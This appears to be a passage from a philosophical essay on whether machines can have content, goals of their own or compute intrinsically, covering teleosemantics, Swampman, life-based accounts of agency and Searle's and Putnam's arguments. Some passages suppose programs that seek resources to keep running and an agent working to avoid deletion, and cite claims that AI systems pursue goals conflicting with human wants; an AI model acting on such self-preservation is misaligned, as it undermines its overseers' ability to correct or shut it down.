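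During training, the network could classify 950 cats and all 1,000 other pictures correctly by the watermark alone, an accuracy of 97.5 per cent. A state that responded to ears and whiskers, but missed 100 cats and responded to 50 other animals, would have been only 92.5 per cent accurate. Once the network relied on the watermark, only the 50 unmarked cats still caused errors, so training put little pressure on it to learn what cats look like.

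If every photograph that an image classifier correctly labeled "cat" in training contained both a cat and a watermark, correlation can't show whether the internal state behind that label is about cats or watermarks. The two interpretations differ only on photographs that contain one without the other.

| New photograph | State | If it is about cats | If it is about watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with watermark | Active | Right | Right |
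| Cat without watermark | Inactive | Misses a cat | Right |
| Lorry with watermark | Active | Wrong | Right |
| Lorry without watermark | Inactive | Right | Right |

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case, a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including things it can't eat. Millikan says the state behind this behaviour is about frog food, because snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when food was there. By the same reasoning, the network's state is about cats, because it improved the score only when the picture showed a cat. The network therefore makes a mistake when the marked lorry triggers that state.

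Karen Neander argues instead that the frog's state is about something small, dark and moving. The frog's visual system can't detect whether something is nutritious, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to nutrition. The frog can still misrepresent things on this view. For example, a frog with damage to part of its brain may try to catch an experimenter's hand. On Neander's account, the network's state is about watermarks, because the network can't detect cats.

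Asking what selection favoured the state for doesn't settle what it means. The question does separate the heart's pumping from its thumping, but in the frog, detecting a dark speck and swallowing food were both steps in the process that spread the trait. Likewise, the network's training involved both the watermark, which activated the state, and the cat, which made "cat" the right answer.

Paul Pietroski supports Neander's side with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. They enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see it, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf in the valley below. Selection favours the kimu's response to red only because it keeps them safe. Millikan accepts that on her theory their state means there are fewer snorf in that direction, not that something is red. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would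 eagerly join them, and might not recognise a snorf standing in front of them.

Neander's answer is more convincing for the watermark too. A fly causes the dark speck on the frog's retina, so the frog at least detects flies by means of the specks. The watermarks came from the agency rather than from the cats, and the state is connected with cats only because of which pictures the agency happened to supply. Millikan's side also faces a complication, because the training procedure compared the network's answers with labels, not with cats. If people had labelled some foxes "cat" by mistake, responding to those foxes would have improved the score, so her method might imply that the state is about pictures labelled "cat".

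What a system does next can also be evidence of what its states are about. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I* suggests judging whether someone has identified a horse "by their own lights" from their later predictions, such as how it will react to a carrot. The network makes no further predictions about cats. If the same state led a robot to listen for purring and put out fish, there would be more reason to say the robot had mistaken the lorry for a cat.

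Some supporters of teleosemantics accept that there may be no precise answer to what a simple creature's state represents. Even so, the network's state is not about dogs or the weather, so its content isn't just whatever an observer chooses. And if Neander is right, training has given the state a content that nobody intended and that contradicts the engineers' name for it.

### Grindrod on language models

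In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) applies Millikan's theory to the words that language models produce. Millikan thinks that words and grammatical forms survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. For example, the function of a declarative sentence is to give the hearer a true belief, even if the hearer doesn't believe the sentence. On this theory, a particular use of a word gets its meaning from its place in a history of use, not from an intention in the speaker's mind.

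An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand isn't continuing this history, because the sentence's function plays no part in explaining the ant's path. Grindrod argues that language models do continue it. Their training makes them sensitive to the reasons people used particular words in the past, so those words' functions help to explain why the models produce them now. He contrasts them with a program that just picks the word that most often follows the previous one. The difference seems to be one of degree, since that program also repeats a word partly because people found it useful.

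Grindrod doesn't think learning to predict text gives a model mental states about the world. He agrees with a 2021 argument by Patrick Butlin that the task concerns only relations between words. A model could become just as good at predicting an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest other ways a model could acquire functions that involve the world, for instance when people rate its answers for truth. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training could make the difference, when models were already impressive without it.

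But a small change in history can change a function, as it does when Dennett's vending machine is moved to Panama. What a model's states are for does not depend on how impressive the model is. Later training for the agents in *Let It Flow* also includes tests of whether software works.

The artificial language shows that a model can predict text without having states about the world, but it does not show that every text-trained model lacks such states. Suppose a state that tracks the distance between towns improves a model's predictions because people tend to mention nearby towns together. The actual distances then help explain why training kept the state. Whether the state is about towns or about patterns in text is a harder version of the question about the frog.

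In their survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues reply that Grindrod's use of Millikan can't justify attributing mental properties to language models. They argue that even if her theory is true and applies to the models, it leaves open whether the models use the connection between words and the world intentionally. They describe Grindrod as relying on a mapping between a model's internal states and the world, but in his account of Millikan the mapping is between sentences and the world. Their conclusion is correct, but it doesn't refute him, because he claims only that the models' words are meaningful. On his account, a model could produce a sentence about Birmingham even if no state inside it was about Birmingham. Grindrod's argument, like Mandelkern and Linzen's about "Peano", doesn't show that the model has original intentionality.

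### Swampman

If content depends on history, something without a history can't have content. Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance to form an exact copy of him. The copy, now known as Swampman, would talk like Davidson, and even his family wouldn't notice the difference. Yet neither evolution nor learning shaped its brain, so according to teleosemantics it has no beliefs or desires, which most people find very hard to accept.

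Dretske tried to weaken the intuition by imagining a storm in a junkyard that assembles a copy of his old car. The needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Nothing designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't broken, though we might want to call it that. Millikan and Neander reply that the theory is about what intentionality is, not about everything we would be inclined to call intentionality. A liquid could look and taste exactly like water and still not be water, because it wasn't H<sub>2</sub>O. The comparison helps only if history determines whether a state is intentional in the way that chemical structure determines whether a liquid is water, which their critics deny.

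The philosopher Nicholas Shea concedes less. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), he accepts that Swampman would have no settled content when it first appeared, which leaves open whether it could acquire some later.

Swampman is easier to imagine as a machine. If someone copies a trained network onto another computer, the copy isn't a Swampman, because its weights still result from the original's training. But suppose a random number generator happened to produce the same weights. Both networks would give the same answers and fail on the same pictures, yet on this view only the trained one could misrepresent anything. That difference wouldn't help an engineer explain a wrong answer.

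*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers an alternative view, in which a state's content depends on its role in a computation. Its example is a network that labels pairs of shapes as same or different. The network can misrepresent two different shapes as the same, which helps explain why it gives the wrong label. This kind of account would treat the trained and random networks alike.

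The Swampman objection has difficulty with parts that don't do what they should. Swampman's kidneys would filter blood and a dialysis patient's no longer do so adequately, but biologists still count the patient's as kidneys because of where they came from. History explains what a faulty part was supposed to do. Swampman is a good reason to doubt that history is also needed to explain what a system does now, since current organisation explains that, but the case provides no other account of what makes a state faulty.

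### Who chose the objective

People choose the score that a network learns to improve, so any functions its states acquire may derive from people. This objection has some force within teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory can explain where intentionality comes from only if the process of selection doesn't itself depend on intentions.

One response is that even ordinary tools don't get their functions from their makers' intentions. Eaton argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that artefacts get them from a history of selection, much as organs do. But people usually reproduce a tool because they want what it does, so its function still depends on other people's intentions, even if not on its maker's.

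A better reply is that a selector's intentions don't determine what the selected states are about. Suppose a pigeon breeder keeps only the birds that fly home fastest, and over many generations they become better at sensing direction from the Earth's magnetic field. The breeder's wish to win races explains why the slow birds didn't breed, but the breeder may never have heard of magnetic fields. If a hawk had eaten the slow birds instead, the same states would have spread for the same reason. It would be strange to say that the pigeons' sense of direction had original intentionality if a hawk did the selecting and derived intentionality if a breeder did.

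The same reasoning applies to the state that tracked employees' ages. People chose the task of predicting resignations, and training kept the state because age was relevant to that task. The reasoning doesn't apply to the word "cat" that the network prints, which means cat because English speakers use it that way. The objection is therefore stronger for a machine's outputs than for the internal states that nobody specified.

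### From content to goals

The network's "cat" state may be about watermarks, but the network isn't trying to find or avoid them. Teleosemantics needs an account of desire to explain goals as well as content.

David Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect that explains why selection favoured it. On his view, beliefs get their content from the desires they work with. If a desire for food and some belief together send you to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire.

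Suppose engineers train a warehouse robot that scores a point whenever a parcel reaches the loading bay. One of its states tracks the parcel's position. Another makes the robot choose movements that bring the parcel closer to the bay, and look for another route when someone blocks the aisle. If training kept this second state because it got parcels to the bay, then on Papineau's account it serves as something like a desire for the parcel to be there, a role the "cat" state doesn't have.

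The account has trouble separating what someone desires from what made the desire useful. People can want sex without wanting babies, even though natural selection favoured the desire because it led to babies. Similarly, the robot's state was useful because it raised the score, but it doesn't follow that the robot wants a high score. It might want the parcel at the bay, or something that merely coincided with both during training. New desires are also a problem, because selection can't have favoured a desire that nobody has had before. The usual reply is that people build new desires out of concepts they already have, and a defender could say the same of an agent that pursues an unfamiliar task.

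A person chose the objective for each of these machines. Suppose instead that programs copy themselves on a computer with limited memory, changing at random now and then, and nobody scores them. Some programs can arise this way without a designer. If a line of programs spread because one of their states tracked free memory, the view implies that the state is about free memory, whatever an observer calls it. If another state made the programs seek memory by different routes, and they spread because this seeking succeeded, they would have a goal of getting memory. That goal would be theirs in the fifth sense distinguished earlier, because no human chose the goal or the standard that favoured it.

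Such goals would probably concern whatever helped the programs to last or copy themselves. But on this view, a program that kept running only because nobody had switched it off would have no goal of staying on, even if it had run for years.

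## The view that only living things have goals of their own

Some philosophers and biologists think that no amount of training could give a machine a goal of its own. On their view, something has goals only if how events turn out matters to it. They think events matter only to living things, because only living things have to keep themselves in existence.

### Serving an end and having one

In the early 1950s, the philosopher Hans Jonas attacked the claim, made by Wiener and others in cybernetics, that feedback explained purpose in both machines and animals. A guided torpedo, for example, measures how far off course it is, turns its rudder to reduce the error, and measures again. Jonas replied that the torpedo serves a purpose but doesn't have one.

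Jonas imagined a human pilot steering a torpedo, which is only an instrument of her purpose. He then replaced her with a regulator that moves the rudder in response to signals from sensors. Jonas thought that the purpose passes neither to the regulator, which is one more mechanical part that runs down like the others, nor to the torpedo as a whole. The torpedo still sinks ships on behalf of whoever launched it. Animals act because they need things, and Jonas held that feedback, however elaborate, can't explain need.

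Suppose the engineers use a pigeon instead. They have trained it to peck at a picture of the ship in return for grain, and its pecks move the rudder. The pigeon has a goal, but that goal is to get grain, and it has no interest in the ship. The regulator steers just as well without wanting anything. This makes Jonas's view easy to accept, but a pigeon differs from a regulator in many ways besides needing food. It can learn and look for grain elsewhere, and it presumably feels things. Any of these might be what gives it goals.

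Jonas also thought that physics could not reveal purpose. An observer who knew only the laws of physics would see molecules coming and going where we see a lion trying to stay alive. We see the lion, he argued, because we are living bodies ourselves. But this gives Jonas no answer to someone who also sees purpose in a machine. Later defenders of his conclusion have a better case because they try to explain what need is in physical terms.

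### Haugeland on caring

John Haugeland, Dennett's co-author in 1987, made a similar point more bluntly when he wrote that computers "don't give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* retells his example of a friend whose pet white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded.

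A translator putting this into German has to decide whether "sheepishly" means that she was simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland thought that only someone who appreciated her embarrassment could choose correctly. He thought that appreciating it takes a sense of oneself as someone who can be embarrassed, which computers don't have.

This has not held up as a prediction about translation. Language models now translate such stories well and can explain why people find them funny, presumably because their training text contains so many accounts of embarrassment. Haugeland's defenders can reply that good translation isn't the same as understanding. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) interprets "giving a damn" as caring and being able to take responsibility, and treats these as conditions for any understanding. If that is right, nobody could build a system that understands language first and add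 caring later. But it would also mean that we can't judge whether a machine cares by its skill with language, so we would need other evidence.

### How an organism produces itself

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a theory of living things as systems that produce themselves. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how it works in a single free-living cell:

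1. Chemical reactions inside the cell turn nutrients into large molecules such as proteins and fats.
2. These molecules fold into working shapes or join into larger structures, such as the cell's outer membrane. They can do this only if conditions inside the cell stay within narrow limits.
3. Proteins in the membrane maintain those conditions by controlling the passage of nutrients, salts and waste.
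4. The membrane and its proteins are themselves products of steps 1 and 2, so none of these processes can continue for long without the others.

Biologists call this arrangement closure, because the parts that control the cell's processes produce one another. The cell is still open to its surroundings, since it needs a constant supply of energy and materials. A candle flame also needs a supply and keeps its shape while wax and air pass through it, but it doesn't make the wick it depends on.

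An organism's existence is also precarious. Its parts wear out, including the ones that do the repairs, so it has to keep rebuilding itself. A rock can last a million years without doing anything, but a cell that stops maintaining itself soon falls apart. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell whether or not anyone takes an interest in it, whereas rust is bad for a car because somebody wants to drive it.

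### From needs to goals and meaning

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the amount of sugar at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with the concentration a few moments ago. If the concentration is rising, it tends to swim longer before tumbling again. Over many runs, it drifts towards the sugar.

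On this view, getting sugar is the bacterium's own goal. The sugar provides energy for rebuilding its body, including the parts it uses to detect sugar and swim. Jaeger says that any organism's primary goal is to continue existing, and that "nobody told it to do so". In his view, self-production isn't enough for agency, because an organism must also act in ways that suit its surroundings. But he doesn't think agency requires thought or intention, so a bacterium's goal in this sense is much simpler than a person's plan.

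On this view, meaning follows from the goal. Sugar is food for the bacterium, and not just another molecule, because the bacterium needs energy. Suppose someone adds a chemical that affects the bacterium's sensors just as sugar does but provides no energy. The bacterium swims towards it and starves. None of its parts is broken, but its response is wrong because of its own need for energy. By contrast, the thermometer in the sun was wrong only because people had hung it up to measure the temperature of the air.

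This account also handles the Swampman case better than teleosemantics does. If molecules came together by chance to form a bacterium, it would need sugar from the start, even though it had no ancestors.

An organism can need something without aiming at it. A bacterium may need to get away from a poison it can't detect, but it isn't trying to. To have a goal, an organism must adjust its behaviour to whether it is succeeding. A warehouse robot also does this when someone blocks its aisle. The only remaining difference is that the robot doesn't need its parcel to arrive. Defenders of this view think this difference is decisive, but the example of bacteria doesn't prove it, because bacteria have both needs and flexible behaviour.

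The bacterium's need for energy also doesn't determine exactly what its state is about. The state could be about sugar, energy, or any molecule that fits the sensor, which is the same problem as in the frog example. Even if the state is about sugar, explaining how a thought can be about Peano would take much more.

### An argument from life to minds

Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?*, an essay by a philosopher that The Conversation first published in November 2026, goes straight from life to intentionality. Its author starts from Brentano's claim that every mental state is about something and argues roughly as follows:

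1. To perceive or think about something is to try to pick it out, so having a mental state is a task.
2. A task requires a goal, so something has mental states only if it originates goals, including the goal of referring to things.
3. People set the final goals of AI agents, and the sub-goals that agents develop are meaningless apart from those human aims.
4. Only living things originate goals, because their mental activity develops out of the processes that keep their bodies alive.
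5. So AI agents have no mental states, conscious or otherwise.

Premise 1 is doubtful, because a tune can come into your head while you are trying to think about something else. The author does point out that even seeing, which feels passive, is a task when we use the patterns on our retinas to find our way around.

Premises 1 and 2 may also be circular. If thinking about rain requires a goal of picking out rain, that goal is already about rain, so it seems to require a further goal. The author could avoid this by saying that the simplest goals, such as keeping a cell fed, aren't yet about anything, but would then need to explain how later goals come to be about something. The author describes a sequence that runs from signals for regulating nutrition and warmth, through pain and pleasure, to symbolic thought. This may be how it happened, but it doesn't explain why only a living thing could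 develop symbolic thought.

The author supports premise 3 with an example from football. A player tries to run past a defender to score, and without that larger goal the run would be mere activity. The larger goal explains why the run makes sense, but not whose goal it is. The lieutenant's route round by the river served someone else's goal, and taking it was still the lieutenant's decision. The author can answer that the lieutenant, like the player, is alive and cares about the outcome. But that answer relies on premise 4, so premise 3 can't independently support premise 4.

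Training can also leave a machine with a goal that nobody chose. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that current AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they start pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. He thinks AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, do have purposes, but that these come from outside the agents.

However, Shea denies that only organisms could ever have purposes of their own. He thinks AI systems could move in that direction and sees "tiny hints" of it already. People could instead choose to develop them as powerful tools. His position is easier to defend than premise 4 because he treats living things as the only known example of something with its own purposes and leaves open whether there could be others.

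### Jaeger on mimicry

Jaeger would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry" and stop using "AI agent". He accepts that a self-driving car can have a purpose and some autonomy, but he thinks it always acts on behalf of the people who supplied its objective, its data and its computer. He says the same of a language model, because its task of completing text, however general, comes from outside. His argument is close to Lovelace's objection and, like hers, doesn't rule out that a goal supplied by someone else could become a machine's own.

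Jaeger's argument about bodies is more original. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its DNA specifies the enzymes that read and copy the DNA. Those enzymes work only after they have folded, and the DNA doesn't specify how they fold. Folding depends on physics and on conditions that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger concludes that a program exists in a closed world of symbols, and that this would still be true if it were put in a robot.

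He also says that a program's instructions and computing environment stay fixed, while an organism keeps constructing the conditions that shape its behaviour. This describes an agent's hardware well but is less accurate about its software, since an agent can write and install new programs and change the settings under which it runs.

Jaeger accepts that some programs already simulate self-production, but he doubts that any simulation could be complete, citing a mathematical argument that goes back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. A simpler reason to think that a simulated cell has nothing at stake is that it doesn't hold any matter together, so no body decays if someone deletes the simulation.

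But this reason doesn't apply to a computer that controls real machines and uses them to build real parts, including its own replacement. Such a system could keep its hardware and software separate and still fall apart if it stopped working. If having goals depends on having to maintain oneself, it is hard to see why the separation should matter. Jaeger's claim that nothing running on a digital computer could be an agent therefore needs more support than the argument from self-production provides. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

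### Consciousness and goals

The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith also connect minds with biology, but their main claims are about consciousness. Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trends but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Part of his case is that describing the brain as a computer is contentious.

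Seth does not think that understanding requires life. Tubali reports in *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is* that Seth thinks something can understand without being conscious. In Seth's view, a language model that had a body and learned by interacting with the physical world might truly understand things without experiencing anything. He could also accept that such a model has goals without changing his position on consciousness.

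Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth with Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, who hold that "life is inherently computational". If they are right, the requirement that something be alive might not rule out computers. But even if growth and metabolism are kinds of computation, most computations are neither, so an ordinary language model would still not be alive.

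In Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026), Godfrey-Smith says that consciousness depends on nervous systems, both the signals between individual cells and the large-scale electrical rhythms that pass through them. He distinguishes consciousness from subjectivity, which means having a point of view. An animal needs a point of view to act well, because it has to take in what is happening and respond sensibly. He thinks plants and single-celled organisms also have some subjectivity, though they may not feel anything.

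He also thinks a robot could have the beginnings of subjectivity if it had many sensors, took account of what they detected, and learned from the consequences of its actions. Such a robot wouldn't be alive. Since he ties subjectivity to agency, his view counts against the claim that only living things can have goals, although he doesn't say outright that the robot would have any.

Godfrey-Smith gives language models a very low score for subjectivity because he sees them as maps of how people use language. This description is more accurate for a model that only continues text than for an agent that runs commands, reads the results and has learned through reward which actions succeed. By his standard, the agent seems closer to the robot. He wants to be cautious about the latest systems, but he thinks they can be extraordinarily capable without having the beginnings of an inner life.

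### Ends that do not serve survival

People often pursue ends that do nothing to keep them alive. A hunger striker, for example, may refuse food until the government repeals a law. In a footnote on such cases, Jaeger writes that most organisms that sacrifice themselves do so to benefit their offspring, relatives or others of their species, and that suicide takes considerable effort because people have to overcome an instinct to survive. But the striker's goal is to get the law repealed, even if it affects none of her relatives.

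Defenders of this view can answer that a thing must be alive to have goals, but that not all its goals must serve its survival. This answer accounts for the hunger striker, but it weakens the original argument. That argument held that getting sugar was the bacterium's own goal because sugar kept it alive. Repealing the law does nothing for the striker's body, so something else must make it her goal, perhaps her reasons for wanting the law repealed, or the way this aim guides everything else she does. Even if this feature first appeared in living things, as flight did, a machine without a body to maintain might have it too.

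### Whose goal it is now

The Conversation essay's use of the word "originating" suggests that a goal belongs to whoever it came from. The chess pupil whose teacher instilled an ambition to win is a problem for this idea. A defender can reply that the pupil was alive and had needs before the lessons began. But then the pupil can have goals because the pupil is alive, wherever a particular goal came from. The same reasoning should apply to machines. If a machine can't have goals because it has nothing at stake, that remains true even if nobody gave it any. If it did have something at stake, a goal that people gave it could become its own. The argument from life therefore depends on whether machines have anything at stake, not on whether people set their tasks.

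### What a machine would have to do

Most defenders of this view accept that artificial life could qualify. The author of the Conversation essay allows that an artificial form of life could have mental states, and Shea's position also leaves room for one. To qualify, a machine would have to do four things:

1. Obtain its own energy and materials.
2. Use them to make and replace its working parts, including those that do the making.
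3. Depend on this work so completely that it would break down for good if the work stopped.
4. Change what it does according to how well its upkeep is going.

| System | Obtains energy and materials | Rebuilds its own parts | Breaks down for good if it stops | Adjusts to its own condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Draws in wax and air | No | It goes out, but someone can relight it | No |
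| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Only from a charger that people provide | No | No | Yes, when its battery is low |
| AI agent on a company's servers | No | No | No | Sometimes, for instance when it runs short of memory |
| Self-building robot (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An animal that has starved to death can't be revived with food, but a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery has run out can sit for a month and work normally once somebody charges it. Returning to its charger is therefore different from feeding itself, though the two may look alike.

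Making its own parts would be the hardest condition for a machine to meet. Computer chips come from huge factories with suppliers around the world, so no single robot could carry the equipment to make them. A group of machines that ran its own mines, power stations and chip factories would come closer. The goals might then belong to the whole group, as some people think they do in an ant colony. A program that copies itself to another computer doesn't meet the condition, because people still build and repair the computers.

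A less demanding case is an agent that has to earn money to rent its servers because the hosting company will delete it if it stops paying. It makes none of its own parts, but people also buy much of what keeps them alive. The agent might have something at stake if that only means having to work to avoid destruction. Defenders of the view could also require it to produce its own body, but they would then have to explain why making the parts matters more than the danger of losing them.

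Backups complicate the case further. If someone keeps an exact copy of the agent, deletion might be more like a long sleep than death, but without a copy it is final. *Let It Flow* reports no such danger for the agent that mined cryptocurrency. The team supplied the agent's processors and electricity, and its upkeep didn't depend on the coins.

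## Whether a physical system computes by itself or only under a description

Defenders of all five views assume that a computer computes. Some philosophers deny that this is a fact about the machine itself. They think computing is observer-relative, like being money or a chair, which means that a thing computes only given someone's use or description of it.

If they are right, "the brain is a computer" is a claim about how people can describe brains, not about brains themselves. A program also could not give a machine a mind, because whether the machine was running the program would depend on people who already had minds. The dispute is about implementation, the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it supposedly carries out.

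Müller (2014) points out in *Pancomputationalism* that someone who says a ball's bouncing is all computation could mean several things. They could mean that it is useful to describe the ball's next position as the result of a calculation, that the position can be explained that way, or that the ball really computes its next position, so that bouncing is nothing but computing. Müller rejects the last claim, because if a hurricane were nothing more than its computation, an accurate computer model of a hurricane would be a hurricane. But a laptop seems to differ from the ball in that it computes, rather than just behaving in ways that people can calculate.

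### Searle's wall

Ten years after the Chinese room, Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), raised an objection that he thought he should have seen at the start. His earlier argument was that symbols don't bring their meanings with them. He now argued that a machine doesn't even contain symbols until somebody treats it as containing them. In outline:

1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules.
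2. No physical property makes something a symbol. A 1 can be a voltage, a water level or the position of a cog.
3. So something is a symbol only because somebody gives it that role.
4. So nothing computes on its own account, though people can describe anything as computing.

Supporters of the computer model were pleased that computers could be made of almost anything. Ned Block had described logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested a flock of trained pigeons. Supporters compared this to the way carburettors can be made of brass or steel. Searle replied that people define a carburettor by its physical effects, which is why nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons, but define a computer only by the 0s and 1s they can assign to it.

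On that definition, far too many things compute. Searle thought that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. The wall would therefore be running WordStar, and a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle thought that a stricter definition, which required a program's states to cause one another, could probably exclude the wall, so his case didn't depend on it. His deeper objection was the step from 2 to 3. A natural object might have exactly the shape of a chair, but it wouldn't be functioning as a chair unless someone used it or regarded it as one. Similarly, he allowed that scientists might find a pattern in his brain that matched a text editor, but denied that they would then have found his brain computing. He concluded that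 "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, rather than being false. In The New York Review of Books, he added that somebody might still give it one.

Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2 alone. Arsenic and snake venom have little in common chemically, but both are poisons because of what they do to a body, and nobody has to assign them that role. Perhaps some states are likewise symbols because of what they do in a machine. To answer Searle, his critics have to say what those states do that makes them symbols.

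### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam did much to popularize the comparison between minds and programs in the 1960s, but in 1988 he turned against it. He argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that takes no input. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them.

On the standard definition, a system implements a computation if some mapping, *f*, keeps the two in step. Suppose the laws of physics take the system from state *p* to state *p*′, and the rules take the computation from *A* to *A*′. Then the mapping must satisfy

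*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p*′) = *A*′

Imagine a rock warming in the morning sun and a traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green.

| Minute | Temperature of the rock | State of the traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10°C | Green |
| 2 | 11°C | Amber |
| 3 | 12°C | Red |
| 4 | 13°C | Green |
| 5 | 14°C | Amber |
| 6 | 15°C | Red |

If we count 10 or 13 degrees as green, 11 or 14 as amber, and 12 or 15 as red, the rock passes through the right states in the right order. Each temperature also leads to the next as the sun warms the rock, so the rock fits the definition. Because it is never at the same temperature twice, we could relabel the temperatures so that it implements any other automaton of this kind for the same six minutes.

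Putnam concluded that having a certain "functional organisation" is just behaving as if one had it. Others have concluded that rocks would be conscious if every rock ran every program and running the right program were enough for consciousness.

### One gate, two functions

The labels for the rock look like a trick, but an ordinary electronic gate raises a similar problem. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, describe a gate with two inputs and one output. The output is high, at 5 volts, only when both inputs are high, and is otherwise at 0 volts.

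| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high counts as 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high counts as 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Engineers would probably call it an AND gate because they usually count high as 1, but nothing in the circuit determines whether high counts as 1 or 0.

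Bishop and Nasuto acknowledge that fewer readings fit as circuits become more complicated. But people can always swap 0 and 1 throughout when reading a circuit. Take a circuit that adds binary numbers of a fixed length and drops any digit that doesn't fit. Given 1 and 2, it returns 3 in the ordinary code but 4 in the swapped code, where every sum comes out one too high. Whether the circuit adds correctly therefore depends on the code.

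Engineers settle the code in advance for a computer they build. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, contrast this with cells, brains and insect colonies, for which a scientist has to infer or impose a code. They also prove that many systems can count as performing infinitely many different computations. Their proof uses systems that can run any program, and treats such a system as a more limited machine by considering only some of its starting states. This multiplicity is harmless, since a phone can be both a calculator and a calendar. The adder is more troubling because it adds correctly under one reading and incorrectly under the other.

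### Inputs that did not occur

In the 1990s, David Chalmers answered Putnam with a stricter definition of implementation. A system implements a computation only if it passes through the right states and would also have done so if it had started in a different state or received a different input.

Suppose our traffic light stays green until a pedestrian presses a button, and then turns amber. If nobody presses the button all morning, a real controller stays green, but it would have turned amber if someone had. Nothing about the rock corresponds to pressing the button. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute and the rock had cooled from 12 degrees to 11, the "light" would have gone from red back to amber. The rock matched the program only because we chose the labels to fit what it happened to do.

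Searle's wall fails in the same way. When someone using WordStar types a "k", a "k" appears on the screen, and a different key would have produced a different letter. Even if some movements in the wall match one session of typing, there is no reason to think they would still have matched if the typist had pressed other keys.

Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak for automata without inputs. An object with a reliable clock and another part that stays in whatever position it started in can meet it for every such automaton. So he also required the states of a computation to have separate parts, each matched to a separate part of the physical system. These physical parts must affect one another as the program specifies. For example, a word processor has to store each letter of a document separately, so that changing one leaves the others alone. It would be an extraordinary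 coincidence if a wall had millions of parts connected in the right way.

The online post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* argues that these examples fail on grounds of computational complexity, which concerns how much work a computation takes. To use the wall to edit a letter, for example, you would first have to work out what WordStar would do at every step so that you could label the movements of the wall's molecules. Working that out would already give you the edited letter, so the wall would contribute nothing to the computation.

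Chalmers's argument therefore answers the examples of the wall and the rock but not the gate. The gate would respond reliably to all four combinations of inputs, including any that never occur, on both readings. He could accept that the gate implements more than one computation, because he denied only that everything implements every computation.

His requirement also helps answer another of Searle's claims. We often explain what a computer did by naming its program, as when we say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi rather than emacs. Searle thought that such explanations refer only to the machine's physics and the programmer's intentions. But if we know which editor is running, we also know what other keys would have done, and this knowledge would be just as useful if we knew nothing about the programmer. Nobody wrote the steps of a trained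 network, so an explanation of this kind can't depend on the programmer's intentions about those steps.

### What a mechanism is for

Gualtiero Piccinini adds that a physical system computes only if it is a mechanism (a set of parts organised to do something together) and computing is one of its functions. To compute, it must turn some states into others by a rule that depends on the differences between the states, not on what they are made of. In a digital computer, these states are "digits", which need not represent anything as long as the rest of the mechanism responds differently to different kinds of them.

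Piccinini's account excludes the wall and the rock because neither has the function of computing. It also excludes the solar system, even though people can calculate its movements precisely. The account also allows for mistakes. Suppose a calculator has a faulty connection and shows 5 whenever someone enters 2 + 2. If we consider only its causal structure, it is perfectly computing some function other than addition, but Piccinini can say that it is supposed to add and has got the sum wrong.

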